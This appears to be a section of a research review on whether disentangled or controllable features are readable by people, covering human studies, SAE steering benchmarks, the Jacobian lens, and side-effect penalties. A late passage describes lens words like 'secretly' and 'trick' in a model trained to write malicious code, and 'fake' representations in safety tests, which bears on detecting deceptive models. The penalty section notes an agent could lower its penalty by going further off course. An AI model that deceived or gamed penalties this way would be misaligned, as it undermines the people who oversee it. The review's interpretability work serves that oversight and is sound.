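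*Enriching Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023) argues that it remains unclear what many scores measure, and derives new ones from logical definitions. It replaces "equal" in these definitions with a distance, "for all" with a sum or a maximum, and "there exists" with the smallest achievable value. For modularity, the paper proves that the resulting score is zero exactly when the definition holds. But the definition allows a feature to take any values, as long as they depend on only one factor. The shuffled column therefore still passes, so the score does not test whether people can read a feature.

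Scores can also miss information that several features carry together. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) illustrates this with the exclusive-or function. Suppose two yes-or-no features each look like a coin toss, but a lamp is on exactly when they differ. Neither feature alone carries any information about the lamp, but together they determine whether it is on. Almost all existing scores would indicate that these features don't represent the lamp. A person who read the features one at a time would also wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

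*Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* (2021) finds a related problem in MIG, which gives credit for some information that other features repeat. Suppose one feature gives the column, a second indicates whether the column is in the left half, and a third indicates whether its number is odd. The second and third together also determine the column, so the representation contains it twice. But each alone carries only one of the column's two bits, so MIG still gives the column (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

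### People rebuilding a picture

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether people could use learned features. They knew of no earlier work that had compared disentanglement scores with people's understanding. In their task, a person sees two pictures that a model has generated from different representations. The person adjusts each feature of the first representation with a slider or a set of buttons, which changes the first picture, and tries to make it match the second. The researchers expected people to do this faster and more reliably when they understood what the controls meant.

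They used three data sets:

- dSprites has five factors: shape, rotation, size, and horizontal and vertical position.
- Sinelines, which they made for the study, has curves that combine a straight line with a wave. Its factors are slope, height, and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase.
- MNIST has handwritten digits, and nobody knows its full list of true factors.

On dSprites and Sinelines, people used an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a model whose sliders were the true factors. All three had five features. People solved a question by reaching 90 percent agreement between the pictures, and could skip it after 30 seconds of active trying. The researchers recorded the share of questions solved, the time taken, how far the sliders moved, the error over time and each person's difficulty rating.

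The study recruited 90 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for these two data sets. Thirty, 15 per data set, did the reconstruction task with all three models, and the other 60 did an older type of test for comparison.

| Data set and model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Questions solved | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
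| dSprites, true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines, true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

In both data sets, people solved more questions with models that had higher scores. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they required a *p*-value below 0.00011. The differences in questions solved between the autoencoder and the true factors met this threshold, but those between the VAE and the other two models did not.

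The two VAEs had the same DCI score, yet people found the dSprites VAE almost as hard as the autoencoder and the Sinelines VAE almost as easy as the true factors. Think-aloud interviews suggest why. On Sinelines, a participant quickly found one slider for slope and another for height. On dSprites, a participant noticed that two sliders moved the object diagonally, along curved paths, found this confusing and resorted to trial and error. This is only one person's experience, and the curvature may have mattered as much as the direction. Still, it is direct evidence that a mixture of horizontal and vertical position can be hard to use even for someone who recognises it. Features learned by an agent with diagonal moves might cause the same trouble.

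Even with the true factors, which are perfectly disentangled, people failed on a quarter of the dSprites questions. Some of these failures may come from the strict matching rule.

### Real digits and more features

For MNIST, Ross and colleagues tested five kinds of model with five features each, then tested two of those kinds with ten features. Another 105 people took part, 15 for each model. Among the five-feature models, participants solved 38 percent of the questions for the autoencoder, 40 percent for the VAE, 51 percent for InfoGAN and 62 percent for a β-TCVAE. InfoGAN and the β-TCVAE are designed for disentanglement. The best result, 73 percent, came from a β-TCVAE that also received digit labels in training, so its users could choose the digit directly.

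The labelled model also had a lower error over time than the autoencoder, 6.3 against 15.7, and this difference met the strict standard. The difference in questions solved did not (*p* = 0.0006). The researchers excluded anyone who failed all seven questions, which left 88 percent of the participants for the labelled model with ten features but only 42 percent for the autoencoder with ten. The published gap between those two models, 71 percent against 35, therefore probably understates the real one.

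Ten other people thought aloud while using three of the MNIST models, and could write a name beside each slider. On average, only a fifth of them could name any of the autoencoder's features. All of them could name at least one feature of each β-TCVAE. Several people independently chose similar names for features of the labelled β-TCVAE, such as "digit" and "number". Names for the unlabelled one agreed less and often described changes from one digit to another.

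With five features, people rated their understanding of the labelled model at 3.6 out of 5, compared with 1.4 for the autoencoder. With ten features, a separate group rated the labelled model at only 2.4. The disentanglement scores don't account for how much a person can keep in mind, and a score that averages over features need not fall as the number of features grows.

### Why an easier test gave the wrong answer

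Ross and colleagues compared their task with an older test, in which people see a picture and guess whether one hidden feature is low, medium or high. To help them, the screen shows either examples of each level or a series of pictures in which only that feature changes. This test comes close to measuring readability, since a person who understands a feature should be able to predict its value.

The test did not reliably distinguish the models. With examples from dSprites, people answered 75 percent of the questions correctly for the true factors and 61 percent for the autoencoder. With examples from Sinelines, they answered 65 percent correctly for the true factors and 81 percent for the autoencoder. People also reported nearly equal confidence for both models. When they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that a dSprites feature made sense, the average was 3.80 for the true factors and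 3.86 for the autoencoder.

The interviews explain this result. People matched pictures by appearance without trying to work out what the feature meant. The autoencoder's examples of "high" and "low" were sometimes so uniform that matching was trivial. Some true factors were hard because "high" and "low" values could look alike. For example, a shape rotated by nearly 360 degrees looks like one that hasn't rotated. Correct predictions are therefore weak evidence of understanding when the test questions resemble the examples.

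The reconstruction task has a similar weakness, because people can solve it by moving one slider at a time and watching the agreement figure. Several participants did this when the features made no sense to them. Ross and colleagues argue that this strategy can't explain all the results. The labelled model could draw a wider variety of digits than the unlabelled β-TCVAE, which should have made searching harder, but people did better with it. People also improved most consistently over time with the models that seemed easiest to understand.

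This weakness matters more for controllable features. On a small board with only two position features, someone could move the square to its target almost as easily with rotated axes as with unrotated ones, by adjusting each slider once. The task would then show little difference between the two sets of features, even though people find the rotated ones much harder to name.

The study supports the general claim that a large difference in disentanglement comes with a large difference in what people can do. It doesn't show which score is best, because each data set with known factors had only three models, DCI and MIG ranked them identically, and the true factors had perfect scores by construction. Ross and colleagues also used the scores to support their assumption that the true factors were easier to understand than the autoencoder's features, so the test's validity depended partly on the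 scores it was checking. The task also requires a model that can generate images, so it can't directly test ACF or the other methods without a decoder.

Later work has tested people on other kinds of learned features, such as concepts that 72 users tried to name from sets of images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports user studies of computed measures, including one of how clearly a set of examples shares a theme. Measures computed with newer, more capable image models agreed better with people's judgements. Comparing a score with people's judgements validates it more directly than comparing it with a list of factors, but a clear theme in a few examples doesn't show that someone could predict a new case.

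### A strong correlation without readers

Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, using four recommendation datasets: Amazon CDs, MovieLens, Yelp and GoodReads children's books. They trained five models that represent each user as a list of numbers. PureSVD factorises the table of users and items, MultiDAE and MultiVAE are autoencoders, and β-VAE and MacridVAE are meant to disentangle users' preferences.

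No one has a list of the true factors behind a person's taste in films, so the researchers built one. For three data sets, they grouped the 100 most popular tags or categories into 20 clusters. For the books, they used the shelves on which readers had placed them. A user counted as having a factor if at least half of that user's items belonged to the cluster or shelf. The researchers then trained one classifier per factor and computed DCI disentanglement and completeness.

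The interpretability measure uses LIME and SHAP, two established methods that estimate how much each feature contributes to a classifier's individual predictions. Averaging these contributions over users gives each classifier a profile of which features it relies on. The measure is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between these profiles. It is 0 when all classifiers rely on the same features in the same proportions, and 1 when no two of them share a feature.

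The correlations between disentanglement and these measures ranged from 0.51 to 0.95, after accounting for dependence among results from the same model or data set. Dervishaj and colleagues conclude that disentanglement is closely linked to interpretability. They found no consistent link between disentanglement and recommendation quality.

However, the two measures in the first correlation are nearly the same. Both come from the same classifiers, and both are high when different factors depend on different features. Suppose there are two features and two factors. The first classifier's importance is 0.9 for feature 1 and 0.1 for feature 2, and the second classifier's is the reverse. The DCI disentanglement is 0.53. If LIME assigns the same importances, the divergence between the two classifiers' importances is also 0.53. The two formulas always give the same number when the importances are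 symmetrical like this. Real importances are less symmetrical, and LIME's differ from the classifiers' own, but one would still expect a strong correlation even if people couldn't read any of the features, and the study didn't test whether they could.

The reproducibility results from Dervishaj and colleagues are more informative. They got a disentanglement of 0.188 for β-VAE on MovieLens, where an earlier paper had reported 0.745. They couldn't obtain the earlier code, and they chose the number of features differently. They also note that the procedure for recovering factors involves several choices. PureSVD, which has no disentanglement objective, scored highest on two of the four data sets. If scores depend this much on how someone builds the models and the list of factors, a score from one paper is weak evidence about whether another paper's features are easier to read.

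### Automatic names and automated judges

The proofs of identifiability don't establish which named factor each feature represents, so someone still has to work that out. Researchers had often done this by hand, and Barami and colleagues automate it in two ways. The first method trains a classifier to predict each named factor and finds the features it relies on. The second swaps a set of features between two samples, decodes the result and has a judge determine which named factor changed. It is slower, but it can find groups of features that affect a factor only in combination. For SKD on videos of animated characters, automatic matching slightly raised M-Swap, from 0.69 to 0.70, and a related score, from 0.67 to 0.71, while also saving the manual work.

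Automatic matching still requires names and labels. For video that has neither, Barami and colleagues use GPT-4o, a 2024 model that accepts images and text, to compare pairs of samples and describe how they differ. A language model groups these descriptions into factors such as hair colour, and GPT-4o then proposes values for each factor and labels each sample. GPT-4o can also act as the judge when researchers change a feature and decode the result.

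The researchers compared its labels with their own on 100 videos of people talking. Agreement was 100 percent for sex, 99 percent for glasses and 92 percent for background colour, but only 72 percent for lighting, 65 percent for age group and 63 percent for shirt colour. They suggest that lighting and shirt colour are ambiguous for people too. This could be true, but one set of human labels can't show how often two people would have disagreed.

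They also ranked the six methods on two synthetic data sets, once with the true labels and once with GPT-4o's, and describe the agreement as almost perfect. Averaging their four scores gives identical rankings for the animated characters. For the 3D shapes, SKD moves from fifth to third, and the rank correlation is 0.83. The scores themselves changed much more. Their own method's modularity on the animated characters, for example, fell from 0.89 to 0.43 with GPT-4o's labels. A judge may therefore be good enough to compare methods on simple videos, even though its scores are unsuitable for measuring how disentangled any one method is.

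This judge can replace a person who labels visible properties, but not someone trying to understand a feature, because it is given the name of the property and a list of possible values. The researchers also didn't test it on features learned from real video. Their best method, trained on the videos of people talking, produced blurred faces, and changing a person's sex also affected the background.

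*DUNE* (2026) gives automated judges a task closer to reading. Three models that accept images each see two grids and choose the more coherent one. Each grid shows the nine images that most strongly activate a different feature. The paper explicitly uses the judges as substitutes for a human evaluator. But in Ross and colleagues' older test, the autoencoder's examples also looked coherent, and people could match them without understanding the feature. An automated judge could likewise favor a feature whose examples look coherent even if people don't understand it. A grid of the strongest examples also doesn't show what the feature does at medium or low values.

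An automated judge also differs from a reader in that it doesn't tire after ten sliders, may have a larger vocabulary than the intended reader, and may detect patterns a person would miss. Researchers could use judges to reject obviously incoherent features and save people's time for the rest. A judge could replace people only if it failed on the same features they do, and agreement on hair colour or rankings doesn't test this.

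### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published study that asks people other than the researchers to read features an agent learned from control.

The simplest useful experiment would change only the objective and keep the world, images, architecture and number of features the same. On the small board, one group of encoders would train on reconstruction alone. A second would add selectivity with the straight agent's moves, and a third would use selectivity with diagonal moves. Episodes would start in random cells so that all the groups see the same pictures. The true column and row would provide an upper limit on how well people can do.

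Each condition would need several random seeds, because Locatello and colleagues found that the seed can matter a lot. The researchers would also have to choose the training settings without looking at plots, so that their sense of what is readable doesn't influence the result.

Participants would then do three things with each feature:

- **Name it.** They would move a slider, watch the picture and write down what the feature means. A second group would receive only this description and two example values to fix the scale, and would predict the feature's value for new pictures. If they couldn't, the name would be less informative than it sounded.
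- **Predict it.** They would estimate the feature's value for a new picture. To prevent matching by appearance, the examples would cover only every other column and row, and the test would use the ones in between. A shuffled feature would then be almost impossible to predict.
- **Detect faults.** They would see a picture with its feature values and decide whether the values were correct. In half the cases, the researchers would have replaced one value with that of a different picture. A harder version would use an encoder whose column feature also changes slightly when a lamp turns on.

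Controllable features have policies that can demonstrate them, and these demonstrations may help people more than any difference in the features themselves. To separate the two effects, half the participants would use only sliders, and the other half would also watch videos of the agent with the feature values on the screen. For the plain autoencoder, the videos would show random behaviour for the same length of time, since extra practice alone could improve people's answers.

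If control makes features readable in general, people should do better with both agents' features than with the autoencoder's. If control selects features that suit the agent, the straight agent's features should help people much more than the diagonal agent's. Giving everyone a few positions labelled with their column and row before a second round could test the view that readability comes from people. If the differences between the groups then disappeared, a few labels would have helped people as much as the control objective did.

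Ross and colleagues needed only 15 people per model because the gap in scores between the true factors and the autoencoder was large. The gap between straight and diagonal features may be much smaller. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 0.3, as in that study, detecting a difference of 0.15 with 80 percent probability would take about 63 people per group. That assumes independent results, but results from people who use the same encoder are related because they all depend on its particular features. If encoders from different seeds vary widely, training more encoders would help more than recruiting more people for each one.

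The experiment would also produce 30 representations of the same world, from ten seeds for each of the three objectives. Researchers could compute FactorVAE, DCI and MIG scores for all of them and measure how well each score predicts people's results. They could also give the same questions to an automated judge and check whether it makes mistakes on the features that people find hard.

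## What this offers for inspecting large trained models

That experiment would need only a few features and a board that anyone can look at. A large language model passes thousands of numbers from layer to layer, and nobody has a list of true factors to compare them with. Interpretability research mainly aims to find out what such a model represents, predict what it will do, and change what it does. Features learned from control would help most with the first of these aims.

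### What control adds to each aim

Suppose a warehouse robot has learned a feature for a door lock and a policy that changes that feature. As with the light switch, an inspector can run the policy to find out what the feature represents, and will also learn that the robot can open the lock. The inspector may not mind that some methods discard whatever the robot can't affect, but mode collapse could hide something the robot can do.

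Predicting behaviour also requires knowing the agent's goals. If two agents are in the same room, and one is rewarded when the light is on and the other when it is off, both can learn the same feature for the light and the same policies for the switch, but they will leave the light in opposite states. An agent that can set ten two-valued factors independently can bring about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. An inspector can learn from the agent's controllable features which combinations are possible, but not which one the agent aims at.

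Selectivity also doesn't guarantee that editing a feature will change the agent's behaviour, because it measures only how actions change features. If someone overwrites the column feature with 9 while the square is in column 3, the agent will act as though the square were in column 9 only if the part of the network that chooses actions uses that feature, which selectivity doesn't require. In the vector version of the 2017 method, the policy network takes the proposed change *φ* as an input, so a person could supply a *φ* and have the agent carry it out. But this would override the agent's choice without changing whatever produced it.

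### Training a language-model agent on the effects of its actions

Researchers could apply the idea of control to large models by training them with a control objective, or by searching a finished model for internal directions that can be changed separately. *ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the first approach. It trains language models to act in two text environments. In ALFWorld, the model does household tasks by issuing written commands, and in WebShop, it searches an online shop for a product that fits a request.

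The usual training gives a reward only at the end of an episode. EnvRL adds two losses for each step,

−log *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) and −log *p*(*a* | *s*, *s*′),

where *s* and *s*′ are the texts that the model receives before and after action *a*. The first loss is low if the model predicts the next text. The second is inverse dynamics, and is low if the model can tell which command came in between. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a standard reinforcement-learning method, the success rates were as follows.

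| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Reward and next-text prediction | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| Reward and inverse dynamics | 71.9% | 66.0% |
| Reward and both losses | 77.4% | 67.0% |

Either loss alone gave most of the gain on WebShop, but on ALFWorld neither helped much without the other. The full gain on ALFWorld was 4.6 points, only slightly larger than the standard deviation of about 4 points between runs. The researchers suggest that ALFWorld's texts often reveal the action, which makes it too easy to guess.

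The researchers measure task success, the number of steps the agent takes and the length of its responses, but not whether its internal features became easier to read. I see little reason to expect that they did. The researchers cite earlier work in which inverse dynamics led representations to drop irrelevant details, but predicting the next text requires the model to keep many of those details. The language model also has no narrow bottleneck that would force it to choose which details to keep. Because a constant weight on the two losses lowered success rates, the researchers reduce it from 0.2 to 0.1 halfway through training and to 0 at the end, when neither loss influences the representation any longer.

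One advantage of text environments for readers is that the actions are already phrases people understand, so a feature that followed one action could be named after it, as Sawada argued for grid worlds. But a click on a web page can replace nearly everything on the screen, and it would be hard to assign such a change to one feature using selectivity.

### Changing one direction in a finished model

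The second route starts after training. For every token (a word or part of a word), each layer of a language model passes on a vector *x*. A single entry of *x* often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which describes *x* with a much longer list of features, *z*, nearly all of which are zero at any one time. A common version minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of active features), with *x̂* = *b* + Σᵢ *zᵢdᵢ*,

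where *dᵢ* is the direction that belongs to feature *i* and *b* is a constant vector. Training thus looks for a way to rebuild each vector from a few directions at a time.

To name a feature, researchers commonly give a language model texts on which the feature is active and ask it for a description. To steer with the feature, they replace *x* with *x* + *αdᵢ* while the model being studied generates text, and run the later layers on the result. If the feature stands for baseball, a suitable *α* should bring baseball into the answer. If *α* is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

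This resembles the original idea because each feature comes with a way of changing it, but the experimenter changes values inside the model, while the 2017 agent acts on a world outside itself. Independence is also a weaker condition here. The agent on the board had to discover actions that move the column and leave the row alone, whereas an experimenter can set any entry of *z* and keep the others fixed. Every feature of every SAE therefore has a selectivity of 1 at the moment of the edit, even if the SAE has learned nothing useful. Whether the change is meaningful depends on its effect on the later layers and the text.

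### Do the features people can name also steer?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting and steering concepts in Gemma 2, a family of open language models from 2024. The researchers tested the versions with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from a public list of SAE features with automatically written labels. A language model wrote texts containing each concept, and they used 144 labelled examples per concept to train the methods that need them.

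To test detection, they measured how often a method gives a higher score to a text that contains the concept than to one that doesn't, where guessing gets 0.5. To test steering, they asked the model to follow ordinary instructions while they pushed it towards the concept. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept's presence, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, but a single 0 makes the whole score 0. The researchers chose the steering strength on half the instructions and tested it on the other half. These are averages over the four layers:

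| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average vectors with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

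LoRA trains a small set of additional weights, and a linear probe is a direction trained only to detect the concept. The probe is among the best methods at detection and the worst at steering. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. So an inspector can sometimes use a direction to detect a concept reliably but not to change the model's behaviour. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor result to the labels, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

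Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, propose that many features have one of two roles. Input features respond to particular words in the text, and output features make particular words more likely to follow. For each feature, they used the model's output layer to list the 20 tokens that the feature's direction favours most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature after the words "In my experience," and measured how much this promoted the listed tokens.

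A feature in layer 8 of the smaller Gemma model had an input score of 0.82 for variants of "primary", but an output score near zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 that favoured variants of "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of both models. High input scores typically occurred in early layers and high output scores in late ones, and few features had both.

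In a language model, the text that activates a feature comes before the text it affects, so someone who named the hair feature from the words that activate it might choose a different name from someone who watched what it does. On the small board, watching the column feature and watching its policy lead to the same name, because a push to the right moves the square and changes the feature's value.

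Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on the larger model, keeping only features with high output scores.

| Steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs in Wu and colleagues' test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAEs in Arad and colleagues' test, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAEs in Arad and colleagues' test, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, comparing the first row with the last. Compared with their unfiltered test, the improvement is 86 percent in layer 20 and 21 percent in layer 31. Filtering also drops the concepts whose features fail, so a comparison with methods that had to handle all the concepts probably favors the SAEs. Still, knowing how a feature affects the output clearly helps in choosing one to steer with.

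Neither study measures how readable each feature is. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, directly compare readability with steering, but for whole SAEs. They trained 90 of them, one for each combination of three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model described each sampled feature from examples, then used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The share of correct predictions is the SAE's interpretability score. This test resembles the second part of readability, predicting a feature's value for new observations, except that a language model makes the predictions instead of a person.

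Across all pairs of SAEs, the rank correlation between interpretability and the AxBench steering score was 0.298 (95 percent confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). Assuming no tied scores, the more interpretable SAE in a pair also steered better about 65 percent of the time. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for SAEs with about 50 active features per token. It was −0.22 for SAEs with about 520, but there were only 15 SAEs at each level, so that negative value could easily be due to chance.

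The researchers next selected the features that most changed the model's confidence about the next token, which improved steering in all three models. They report that the correlation between interpretability and steering then vanished. But the correlation they give, −0.069 with a confidence interval that includes zero, is between interpretability and the percentage improvement from selection. Suppose one SAE improves from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.20. Both improve by 100 percent, so interpretability doesn't predict the improvement, but the more interpretable SAE still steers twice as well. The result therefore doesn't show that interpretability is unrelated to steering among the features that steer best.

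Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found a closer link when people supplied the labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, then looked for a tag that this share could predict. To count as a good match, a feature had to be active on most posts with the tag and on few without it. They kept up to 50 matches per forum and tuned the steering strength separately for each.

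On several forums, these features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Arad and colleagues' output score was one of the filters used to choose the features, but removing it made only a modest difference. Features chosen only for matching people's tags usually steered the model too. The chosen features did better than random ones even with their old automatic labels, so clearer labels were not the only reason for the improvement.

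Jørgensen and Hansen's study contradicts AxBench less than the two titles suggest. They tested a small number of the best matches from an SAE with about 131,000 features, whereas AxBench sampled concepts from a ready-made list. They also tuned their method partly on steering results, although it worked on a layer they had not used for tuning. Their study supports the claim that some features are both readable and useful for steering. It can't show how common such features are, and it leaves out any concept that nobody tagged.

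Other results suggest that meaning alone doesn't determine how well a feature steers. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer, and that one concept may be split among several features. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) predict steerability without running the model, using the angles between a feature's direction and its neighbours. These angles partly predict how much steering the feature needs (rank correlations of up to 0.546 in size). In one model, they indicated whether a feature could steer at all, but did not predict the ranking of those that could. An inspector could use such a test to screen features, but not to learn what they mean.

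### Representations that a model can put into words

The methods above find features first and names afterwards. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the words. For each token in a model's vocabulary, their "Jacobian lens" finds a direction that makes the model more disposed to produce that token, now or later. They compute

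*J*_ℓ = 𝔼[∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*],

which is the average effect of a small change in the vector *h* at layer ℓ and position *t* on the last layer's vectors at the same position and all later ones. The average covers 1,000 texts, so that it reflects a general disposition and not the use of a word in one context. Applying *J*_ℓ and then the model's output layer to any internal vector gives a ranked list of words.

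The researchers mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 such two-step questions, this kind of swap produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 70 percent of the time.

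Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these word-related directions matter more than the rest of the representation. They split the model's vector for a concept into a combination of 16 lens directions, which accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance, and the remainder. They asked the model to think of, say, a sport and name it, then swapped one concept for another using either part, at equal strength. Swapping the lens part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. Similar tests on two-step questions gave 61 and 28 percent, and the 28 percent fell to 6 percent when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering through the lens directions.

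The model can do some tasks without using these directions. When the researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the model's representation of a question about a Spanish passage, the model named a French author instead of a Spanish-language one, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, it broke lines at the right length without any number appearing in the lens. When the model was asked how long a line was, the number did appear there, and exchanging it for another changed the answer.

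This bears on Bengio's argument that a small part of an agent's representation should be easy to put into words and available for reasoning. The model has something like this, though it was not trained to. There is strong evidence that words matter to some of its reasoning, because the conclusion changed when researchers changed the representation. The same evidence gives much weaker support to the general claim that high-level variables have names. The lens searches only for directions tied to single tokens, so it would miss a variable that has no word or needs several. The model also learned from text, where naming things is useful in almost every task, whereas an agent that pushes squares never needs names.

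The Spanish passage is slight evidence against the general claim. The passage's language is a high-level variable with a common name, and the model needs it to continue the text, but continuing the text did not depend on the direction for that name.

The model can, however, change some of its own internal states on request. When the researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" appeared in the lens. When they told it to ignore a concept, the concept appeared less often, but still more often than with no instruction. The researchers report that this ability is largely confined to the word-related part. In this case, what the model can control overlaps with what people can read, although the controller is the model itself, not an experimenter or an agent acting on an outside world.

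The lens may also help reveal what a model is aiming at, a question that controllable features leave open. In a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests, it showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing these representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. Such words are useful leads for an inspector, who would still need to test what role they play. *J-Space*, an explainer published on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can at least try the method.

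### Does control imply understanding?

In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone suggested that what is controllable is understandable, which is a stronger claim than any of these papers makes. If the agent has the control, the diagonal moves and the one-lever room show how its controls can differ from a person's concepts. The suggestion is more plausible if a person has the control, because they can experiment. They can guess what a feature does, adjust it with a slider in a new situation and see whether the guess was right.

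But in AxBench, prompting gave the best control of any method, even though it requires no knowledge of the model's internal features. A person can write "mention baseball in every answer" and get the desired result without learning how the model represents baseball. Fine-tuning came next among the widely used methods, and it adds weights that nobody has to read.

The converse fails too, as the flickering lamp and the linear probes show.

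If a person can change one thing, see that other things stay the same, and predict the result in situations they haven't tried, then they understand that thing at least well enough to name it. The prediction matters most, because without it people can control a picture and still not understand the features, as some did in Ross and colleagues' reconstruction task. Independent changes make prediction easier because there is less to keep track of. That is a good reason to look for controllable features, but it doesn't guarantee that people will understand them.

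### Penalties for side effects

Safety researchers have a practical use for state variables that people recognise. A robot told to fetch a box may knock over a vase on the way if its reward doesn't mention vases. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for unnecessary changes. A simple version compares the state *s*′ after the agent's action with the state *s*′₀ that would have followed if it had done nothing:

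penalty = Σᵢ *wᵢ* |*fᵢ*(*s*′) − *fᵢ*(*s*′₀)|.

The weight *wᵢ* represents how much people mind a change in feature *i*. A gate that shuts on a timer shuts in both states, so it adds nothing to the agent's penalty. The penalty therefore covers only what the agent can affect, which is what the controllable features are supposed to capture. Leaving the weather out of the representation does little harm here, because the agent can't affect it.

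Readability matters because someone has to choose the penalty weight for each feature. Suppose the square on the small board stands for a trolley that may move up and down freely but shouldn't change columns. With straight features, the designer gives the column a weight of 1 and the row a weight of 0. With the features turned by 45 degrees, a push to the right changes both features by 0.71, and so does a push down. The penalty for either push is 0.71(*w*₁ + *w*₂), so no choice of weights can forbid one and allow the other, even though the turned features contain all the information about the trolley.

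The shuffled column feature, with values 3, 1, 4 and 2, causes a different problem. Moving from column 1 to column 2 gives a penalty of 2, but continuing to column 3 lowers it to 1, so an agent could reduce its penalty by going further off course. Even an ordered feature can be misleading if nobody knows its scale. The identifiability proofs allow each feature to be stretched, and a feature with values ten times as large gets ten times the penalty for the same change in the world. A person can correct this by changing the weight, but only after finding out what the feature measures.

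A designer could avoid naming the features by giving them all the same weight. The robot would then treat a broken vase and a displaced speck of dust alike if both changed their features by the same amount. A penalty large enough to protect the vase might keep the robot from moving at all.

The agent also has to discover that it can change the vase. If its policies never touch the vase during training, selectivity doesn't reward learning a separate feature for it, and the designer has no vase feature to attach a weight to. To learn the feature from control, the agent has to break some vases during training, preferably in a simulator.
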